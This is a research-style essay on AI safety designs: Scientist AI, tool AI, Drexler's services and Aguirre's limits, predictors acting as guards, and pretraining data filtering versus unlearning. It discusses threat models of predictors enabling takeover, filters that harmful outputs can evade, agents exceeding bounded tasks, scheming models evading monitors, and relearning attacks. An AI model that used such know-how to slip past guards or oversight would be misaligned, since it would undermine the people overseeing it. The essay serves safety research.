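In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to build Scientist AI. Its main theoretical work since then is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds an "Explainer", which proposes intermediate statements rather like the steps of a proof. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and uses those estimates to improve its answer.

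LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such a predictor as "disinterested", meaning that it has no stake in what its predictions bring about. The mathematical argument for this design puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Suppose we sort all the predictors that training could start from by how far their answers are from the honest ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one distance. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share.

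Bengio and colleagues think *R* is tiny because a takeover, for example, would require the predictor to underestimate the danger in many answers that fit together. If a harmful plan needed 30 particular errors, each with an independent 50% chance, only about one predictor in a billion would make them all. If training could make such predictors at most a thousand times more common, they would make up at most about one in a million.

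The calculation changes completely if the errors have a common cause, because one mistaken belief, such as that a certain group of people is harmless, could produce all 30 at once. *C* is also uncertain. Training that never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers does not directly favour dangerous answers, but it could still favour them by accident. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but a developer would need to estimate them for a real system before relying on the limit.

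Their argument also doesn't cover the dangers of honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, prompts designed to trick the system, or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. It sets requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but doesn't supply a finished algorithm for it.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says researchers are still building Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that when LawZero launched, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models first, then persuade donors, governments or companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models. The Canadian and German governments have since provided C$300 million, partly for computing power, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The money should allow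 much larger experiments, but it isn't evidence that the design will work at the size of the leading models.

### Choosing experiments

Scientists have to decide which experiments to do, and many people would call that planning. Bengio and colleagues suggest scoring each possible experiment by how much information it should provide about which theory is right. In the fish example, suppose the official can run one test in a tank, and that the test is perfectly reliable:

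| Test | Fish die if the cause was | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser in cool water | Fertiliser alone | 0.99 bits |
| Hot water without fertiliser | Heat alone | 0.86 bits |
| Fertiliser in hot water | Any of the three | 0 bits |

One bit is the amount you learn from seeing how a fair coin landed. The first test is best because its result is the hardest to predict. The official learns nothing from the third, since all three theories predict dead fish.

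Choosing experiments this way means searching possible actions for the one with the best result, which is what worries Yudkowsky. The score also ignores harm, and poisoning a hundred real lakes might provide more information than poisoning one tank. Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of Scientist AI reject dangerous experiments and have people carry out the rest. They would also exclude any experiment that involves tampering with the source of the information.

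Those precautions seem adequate for choosing one experiment at a time, but a long research programme is harder. Building a telescope provides no information about the stars for years, so a system that always chose the most informative next step might never suggest it. Either people would have to plan the programme, or the system would have to look many steps ahead and so do much more of the planning its designers want to avoid.

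### A predictor as a guard

Scientist AI could also check the actions of other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor would estimate the likely consequences, and a separate program would block the patch if the probability of harm was too high. *AI Safety* recommends combining this with independent checks and operational controls.

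Bengio says the guard must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask why anyone would then use the untrusted agent. They also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some AI systems could produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones.

The proof concerns systems designed to defeat the filter, so it doesn't show how often a guard would miss an ordinary agent's mistakes. A company might still need the agent because judging a plan can be easier than inventing one, just as a good editor may not be able to write a novel. But if Scientist AI could also invent plans, the company would be tempted to use it in place of the agent.

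### Tools that only give advice

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested a simpler way to separate knowledge from action, which he called "tool AI". His example was Google Maps. The program compares routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought programmers could almost always keep the calculation separate from the action, so a very powerful AI could remain a tool.

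Unlike Scientist AI, a tool can search for the plan that best achieves a goal. Its safety therefore depends much more on the person who reads the plan. The tool's summary of the plan may leave out a serious drawback, and someone who has followed a hundred good recommendations may not look closely at the next one.

*Tools want to become agents* describes another difficulty. Suppose a company asks its tool for the best plan that uses only the company's own resources. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the cleverest, so the best plan may be to let it act on its own. The company can refuse, but each time it does, it knowingly chooses a plan that the tool rates as worse.

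The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that companies won't keep refusing to build AIs that act on their own. People want a task done more than they want instructions for doing it. Human approval also takes time. If a program and a person each take one second over a decision, making the program infinitely fast only doubles the speed of the whole process. A competitor that removes the person can go as fast as its program allows.

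Gwern's more original argument is that agents will also understand the world better, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a learner has to find a boundary among 1,000 possible positions. If it can choose where to look, it can halve the possibilities each time and find the boundary in about ten steps. With randomly chosen examples, it would need roughly a thousand. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that people had never reached.

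He has a good case for letting a system choose its data, but choosing data doesn't require goals in the outside world. His examples include attention, the mechanism that lets a language model give more weight to the most relevant words in a passage. Attention involves choice in some sense, but it isn't dangerous. Scientist AI could also generate its own practice questions and suggest informative experiments. Most of the knowledge about the world in language models also came from predicting a fixed collection of text.

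The economic argument is harder to answer. An agent can always imitate a tool by only giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as useful as the best tool. Proponents of tools can reply that buyers also care about safety, or that governments should make unsafe agents unprofitable.

### Many services, or two out of three

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed dividing the work among many AI systems. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes separate AI services for translating documents, designing buildings, writing software and so on. Each service has a bounded task and limited time and resources. A translation service might need to know a great deal about people and politics, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

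Some of these services would help develop new ones, so the collection could learn to do almost anything without any single system pursuing a broad goal. Gwern's essay notes that Drexler expects narrow tools to win economically despite the advantages of agents. The popularity of general language models is evidence against that prediction, although a company can use one general model to provide many separate services.

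An agent given a bounded task may still act outside those bounds. METR described agents that went far outside a limited cyber test. Someone could also connect a planning service to services that write code, spend money and send messages, and the combination would be an agent even if none of its parts were. Drexler doesn't dismiss this danger. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

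Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would allow any two of autonomy, generality and intelligence at a high level, but not all three:

| Has | Lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and intelligence | Generality | An expert self-driving car |
| Generality and intelligence | Autonomy | A brilliant adviser that needs constant supervision |
| Autonomy and generality | Intelligence | A household robot that is mediocre at everything |

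Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which also supports LawZero. He accepts that companies have strong reasons to build the full combination, so he wants governments to prevent it. He would make developers of systems that combine all three strictly liable for any harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from this liability. He also wants legal limits on the computation that companies use to train and run AI.

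This is the most flexible of the proposals because it doesn't require a new kind of AI. Its weakness is that the brilliant adviser already has two of the three qualities. If a user can add the third, autonomy, with a little software, the law has to control what every user does with the adviser as well as what its developer sells.

### How hard is it to turn a predictor into an agent?

Bengio and colleagues explain how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent. The user asks the predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out, tells the predictor what happened and asks again. A simple program can run this loop. The predictor doesn't change, and it doesn't need any goals because the goal is in the question.

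Putting a model in a loop may not be enough to make it a good agent. An agent can't check every possible plan, so it needs a good sense of which few are worth considering. When researchers tested GPT-4 in a simple loop on everyday website tasks in 2023, it completed about 14% of them, compared with 78% for people. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that a newer model it had trained by reinforcement learning to use a computer scored 58% on the same test.

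The extra training can cost much less than the original training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model cost about $5.6 million and that turning it into the reasoning model R1, in 2025, cost $294,000, about 5% as much. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score of an early version of R1 on a mathematics contest from 15.6% to over 70%. However, R1 learned to reason at length rather than to act in the world.

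A July 2025 project by Agentica and Together AI is more relevant because it trained a model to act. The team used reinforcement learning to make the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model better at repairing software, which involves reading files, changing code and running tests. The training took six days on 64 processors, which would cost roughly $25,000 to rent. The model's success rate on real programming problems rose from 23% to 42%. Qwen3 had already learned to reason and follow instructions, so this was only the last stage of turning a predictor into an agent.

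Once a model has had such training, it may need very little software. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 65% of the same problems using mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines, at less than a dollar per problem. The problems came from public code, so models may have seen some of the answers during training.

The software around a model, called a harness, can still make a big difference. In the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 tests, a different harness greatly raised even GPT-6 Astra's score, though a harness built for one game could be useless on another.

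The best agents probably take far more computation to train than these examples suggest. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for the original training. A small team can make a useful agent from a good predictor, but may not be able to match the leading companies' agents.

None of these experiments started with anything like Scientist AI. Such a system might be harder to convert than a language model, because it wouldn't have learned to imitate people doing things, or easier, because it could supply the reliable estimates of each action's results that the loop depends on.

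*llms as a planning overhang* suggests that good predictors could make later agents dangerous sooner, since whoever builds an agent can give it the understanding the predictor has already gained. People also have reasons to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are making their models act more like agents because customers want this.

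Bengio and colleagues agree that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident. They propose securing the system and adding a guard that refuses dangerous requests, with laws and treaties to address the remaining risks. The guard is separate from the predictor, so someone who stole a copy of the predictor could run it without the guard.

### What each design would separate

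If these designs work, they separate understanding from goal pursuit in different senses:

| Design | Possible in principle? | Achievable by known methods? | What would end the separation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Probably | Not yet shown for a powerful general system | A loop that acts on its answers |
| Tool AI | Yes | Yes, for programs like Google Maps | Letting the program carry out its own advice |
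| Drexler's services | Yes | Yes, for tasks that people can define in advance | Connecting the services to pursue a broad goal |
| Aguirre's limits | Yes | Yes, since many current systems lack at least one of the three qualities | Weak enforcement, or users adding the missing quality |

Of the four designs, only Scientist AI is meant to keep a very broad and powerful system free of goals through the way it learns. The system could keep learning without gaining goals, because new observations would go into a fresh round of training that still didn't reward it for its effects on the world. But an owner who wanted an agent could turn the system into one, and the same is true of the other three designs.

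## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of a capable model?

Tool AI, Scientist AI and the other designs restrict what a system does with its knowledge. A developer can also try to leave some of the knowledge out, which is the most direct test anyone has done of whether abilities can be separated. The developer trains two copies of a model in the same way, except that one copy's training data leaves out a certain field, and then tests both on every subject. If the abilities depend on each other, the copy trained without the field should be worse at other subjects too, or should learn the field anyway. Correlations between hazardous knowledge and general ability can't settle this question, because they come from ordinary models, most of which were trained on text about the hazardous subjects.

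The results matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block dangerous requests. Someone who downloads a model can remove such blocks, but will find it harder to add knowledge the model never had.

### Removing knowledge after training

Researchers first tried to remove knowledge from finished models, an approach called unlearning. One well-known method, RMU, trains a model further so that its internal activity moves towards a random pattern when a text concerns the forbidden subject and stays the same for other texts. The model then does badly on tests of the forbidden subject and about as well as before on other subjects.

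The main weakness of unlearning is that further training usually restores the knowledge within a few hundred steps, even if that training isn't about the forbidden subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, one of the strongest unlearning methods. The protection quickly stopped working when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. Unlearning seems to suppress knowledge rather than erase it.

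### Filtering out whole documents

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that had never learned the unwanted knowledge in the first place. They chose topics in biology that are close to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves, and built a filter with two stages:

1. A language model went through 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted topics and listed their key terms. A simple program then searched all the training documents for those terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data.
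2. A small classifier, which had learned from about 198,000 labelled documents, examined the rest. It estimated how likely each one was to be about the unwanted topics, and the program dropped those that scored above a threshold.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model, because it only checked the documents that the word search had flagged.

The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. In practice they relied mostly on the word search. Their strong filter used only the word search and dropped every document it flagged, between 8% and 9% of the total. Their weak filter used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, where it dropped about 5% of documents.

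A standard multiple-choice exam about the hazardous topics was a poor measure of what the models had lost. Guessing would score 25% and the unfiltered model scored about 50%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore made two stricter versions. The first kept only questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. The filtered models did worse on it than the unfiltered one, though circuit breaking reduced scores even more. In the second, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

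The models trained on filtered data showed no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology, even though the filter was crude. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that it catches 98% of the documents it targets, but that those documents make up only 44% of what it removes. A developer can apparently remove a good deal of harmless biology along with the harmful kind without a noticeable loss in other subjects.

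The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing topics through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about them, more than ten times as much as protections added after training could withstand. That is only about 0.06% as much text as the original training used, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that it isn't much and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good text would be harder to get than computing power, since the exam and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make.

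The researchers expected that teaching a model false information would work even better than leaving the hazardous information out, so they had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with mistakes and added the results to the training data. This didn't help, and some models scored higher on the hazardous topics. The rewritten documents may have made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

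These results are strong evidence that a model can lack knowledge of one field and perform normally in others. They are weaker evidence about advanced science, because a model of this size can't do biology research with or without the missing documents. A model that can design new vaccines might be much worse at it without those documents.

### Filtering single words

If a page about gardening contains two sentences about a disease, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or discard the whole page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Medical knowledge is harmless, but even small models show a measurable loss when it is removed.

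To get labelled examples, the researchers used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, some of which respond to medical text. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of those features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens, so that all of "insert the catheter" would count, not just "catheter". They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to find the medical tokens in all the training text. They then tried two treatments, letting the model read the medical tokens without being trained to predict them, or replacing the tokens with a blank placeholder.

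They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted the next token of medical papers. The largest model with placeholders did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered out whole documents instead, the largest model did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both gaps grew with the size of the model.

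The figure of 7,000 is less reliable than it looks because it depends on extending the trend well below the smallest unfiltered model. Training text grew in step with model size, so the largest model used only roughly 900 times as much computation as the smallest. Testing prediction also makes the method look more effective than it is, since a model that was never trained to produce the word "catheter" will give it a very low probability even where it has learned something about its meaning.

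Question-answering tests still support the main result. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology, and not noticeably worse in other subjects. They answered the public's health questions correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One of their wrong answers was "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

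Removing medical knowledge from a model may also make it harder to train the model to refuse health questions, depending on how the knowledge is removed. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered the others. The model that had lost whole documents refused both kinds at similar rates. A developer could therefore combine token filtering with refusals, at least if it is enough to refuse questions about the whole field, because the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another.

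Filtering matters more for bigger models because a model learns more from each medical text as it grows, and a filtered model has few such texts to learn from. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same pattern in models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the fields that were removed and stayed small on the fields that were kept. If general ability alone could supply a missing field, the gap on removed fields should have narrowed.

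### Confining a field to one part of the network

Filters make mistakes, and Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in wrong labels made theirs much less effective. Shilov and colleagues tried to tolerate such mistakes with knowledge localisation, in which the model learns the unwanted field in a part of the network that can be deleted afterwards.

The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and set out to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer they reserved a small part of the network, one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved part. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. The remaining articles trained the whole network. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

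The advantage is that a mislabelled article does less harm. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in biology, biology articles mostly change that part even when they are unlabelled. The team measured this on a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. When 144 million tokens of Spanish went unlabelled, the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about one million.

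In the Wikipedia experiment, localisation removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at any given level of performance in other subjects. It also made training about 5% or 6% less efficient. Filtering didn't reduce efficiency, because the models trained on other articles instead.

Roland and colleagues turned the idea into a set of removable modules, one each for virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. A developer could keep the virology module for a hospital and remove it for a bank. Their model with 800 million parameters came close to matching five separate models, each trained on a different selection of the data. Training it took one run instead of five and about a fifth of the compute.

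A single network can hold knowledge of several fields in a way that lets a developer remove one of them. Ordinary training doesn't produce this arrangement, which may be why unlearning works so badly. The researchers had to impose it from the start of training and decide in advance which fields they might want to remove.

### What developers have tried

Anthropic has tested filtering on its own models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy (2.9 of 8.7 percentage points). Scores for general knowledge, code and prose didn't fall significantly.

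That is a modest effect on a model that knew little to begin with. Choosing the filter was also harder than the researchers expected. A classifier based on a large model was the best at sorting artificial examples, but real training documents are much more varied, and adding the classifier to the pipeline as a second check eliminated the benefit and slightly raised the hazardous score.

O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies said they filtered their data, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. More recent filtering can still be fairly basic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal information, but leaves filters for specific harms to future training.

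### Does the gap last?

A model that lacks knowledge of a field can still acquire it from documents a user supplies, from further training, or by working it out. The model's ability to learn matters in all three cases, and filtering its training data barely affects that ability.

The quickest way to give a filtered model the missing knowledge is to supply documents that contain it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the missing topics, each of which a non-expert could answer after reading the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, although it was fragile under further training, so the two protections partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Neither held when the researchers combined supplied documents with further training.

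Questions like these test reading more than knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it without a model's help. A stronger model that can find and combine a hundred papers is more worrying. A developer might also use this weakness for good, by giving a filtered model access to sensitive documents only when it works for trusted users.

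Estimates of how much further training closes the gap differ enormously. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared several protections on models with about a billion parameters and added one of their own, called suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Here are their results beside those of Shilov and colleagues:

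| Study | Protection | Further training needed to match the unfiltered model (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Unlearning | 13 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Filtering out biology articles | 85 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Filtering out related subjects too | 92 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Localisation | 92 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering out documents | 0.10 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 |
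| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering out tokens | 0.23 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering and suppression | 2.09 |

The two tests measure different things, so the nearly thousandfold gap between their results doesn't show that filtering was that much weaker in the second study. Shilov and colleagues retrained their models on Wikipedia articles, the same kind of text as before. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens they had collected, or about 137 million. Their filtered models needed about two-thirds of that amount to catch up, so they did have to learn the subject again.

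Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on educational web pages, then retrained them on medical research papers. Any model would first learn how such papers are written, which improves its predictions without teaching it much medicine. The unfiltered model had not practiced on such papers before the comparison, so the figure of 0.10 million tokens probably understates how much training it takes to relearn medicine.

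Their comparison between sizes is more informative, because the test was the same each time. After document filtering, a model with 113 million parameters needed 0.13 million tokens to catch up. A model nine times as large, trained on nine times as much text, needed 0.10 million. Suppression was harder to undo. The smaller model needed 0.39 million tokens and the larger one 2.09 million, but as a share of the original training this was a fall from about 0.017% to 0.010%. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models need less further training, relative to their original training, to catch up.

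The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow, but closing it takes a smaller share of the compute used to train the model. Both findings would make sense if filtering removes a model's skill in a subject but not its ability to learn it. A larger model would have learned more from the removed text, so it loses more to filtering, but it also learns the material faster once someone provides the text.

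Much less is known about whether a model can work out a missing field for itself. There is some reason for concern, as Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from scraps of it in the English documents it was trained on. They also mention possible "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective as models grow, then less effective once they are very good at learning from a few stray examples. The results of Roland and colleagues show no sign of this up to 5 billion parameters, though leading models are much larger.

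Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't help O'Brien's filtered models on the missing topics, so the knowledge doesn't simply reappear. But nobody in these studies gave a filtered model a hard problem and let it reason for hours. Such a model couldn't deduce the result of an experiment it had never read about. It might deduce a method, though, if the principles behind it also appear in harmless textbooks, and people want AI scientists to invent methods that nobody taught them.

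### How long a delay does filtering buy?

A rough estimate shows how these numbers could translate into time. Suppose that filtering multiplies the computation needed to reach a given skill by *F*, and that effective computation, which includes better training methods as well as more hardware, grows by a factor of *g* each year. Filtered models will reach the skill that unfiltered models have today after:

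log *F* ÷ log *g* years

If *F* is 1,000 and *g* is 10, this is 3 ÷ 1, or three years. Other values give:

| *F* | Delay if *g* = 3 | Delay if *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 7,000 | 8.1 years | 3.8 years |

Because of the logarithms, a much better filter gives only a little more time. With *g* at 10, raising the factor from 30 to 7,000 adds less than two and a half years.

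The estimate may be too low, since *F* rises with model size. Suppose that *F* starts at 1,000 and grows 3.2 times with each tenfold increase in computation. After six years, computation will have grown a millionfold and *F* will have reached a million, so the delay is six years instead of three. If *F* rose tenfold each time, the filtered models would never catch up. If U-shaped scaling sets in, *F* will fall and the delay will be shorter than the table suggests.

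All of this holds only if the model learns the field solely from text that slipped through the filter. Someone who wants the skill and has the missing text can train the model on it, and then *F* hardly matters. The delay is the time needed to collect good documents and do some fairly brief training. One company's filter also doesn't delay users who can turn to another company's unfiltered model. Filtering can delay a model from picking up a field by accident for years, but it may delay a determined group of experts by only weeks or months. The delay may be longer for people who couldn't judge which documents to use.

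### Why planning is harder to leave out

Filtering works on virology because most of it is in a small number of documents with recognisable words. O'Brien and colleagues think this is the important difference between knowledge and propensities. A model can't guess a precise fact it has never read, but it can be rude or go along with a harmful request without precise facts.

Experiments on behaviour support this. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to build safe behaviour into a model from the start, partly by filtering out unsafe text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, models with this kind of filtering were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model needs to have seen some harmful requests to recognise them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems to work better for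 broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

Planning and persuasion are abilities rather than propensities, but they are at least as widely spread through the training data. Recipes, repair manuals, military histories and most novels contain plans. Advertisements, sermons and letters asking a landlord for repairs are all attempts to persuade. A filter that removed all of this would leave a model very little to learn from. When Rathi and Radford removed up to half of all tokens to filter out medical text more thoroughly, the models got worse at everything.

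A small experiment by Roland and colleagues shows that a model can still learn much about a topic without that topic's documents if other documents contain similar material. They trained models on children's stories and left out certain themes. A model trained without stories labelled as being about deadlines still predicted them as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through its training. Most of what happens in a story about a deadline also happens in other stories. By contrast, leaving out medical documents set Rathi and Radford's largest model back in medicine to the level of an ordinary model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation.

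Training a model to do useful work would also restore any planning ability that had been removed. Developers use reinforcement learning to make models finish long programming jobs, which requires noticing obstacles and getting around them. This gives the models practice in planning but not in virology.

Cyber security falls in between. Roland and colleagues trained their removable cyber security module on research papers, while the rest of the model trained on large amounts of ordinary computer code. They judged the removal by how badly the model then predicted such papers, but a model that predicts them badly may still be able to break into a computer. If Anthropic is right that Claude Mythos Preview became good at hacking by becoming good at programming, removing what a model learned from the papers might make little difference if it is still good at programming.

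None of these teams tried to remove planning or persuasion. The closest proposals would withhold information that a scheming AI could use. Chen and colleagues suggest leaving research papers that describe how AIs could deceive people or sabotage their work out of the training data, which might make a model both less able and less inclined to do so. Rathi and Radford suggest leaving out descriptions of how researchers test and monitor models. Either might help, because a model is more likely to be caught by safeguards it has never read about. But it would still have the general ability to plan, and if it could search the web, it could look up the missing information.

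Localisation might work better than filtering for an ability that appears throughout the training data, because it doesn't need every example to be labelled correctly. Someone would still have to label enough examples of dangerous planning to start the process, and say how they differ from examples of planning a software project. If the network can't detect a difference, deleting the part reserved for dangerous planning would remove both kinds of planning.
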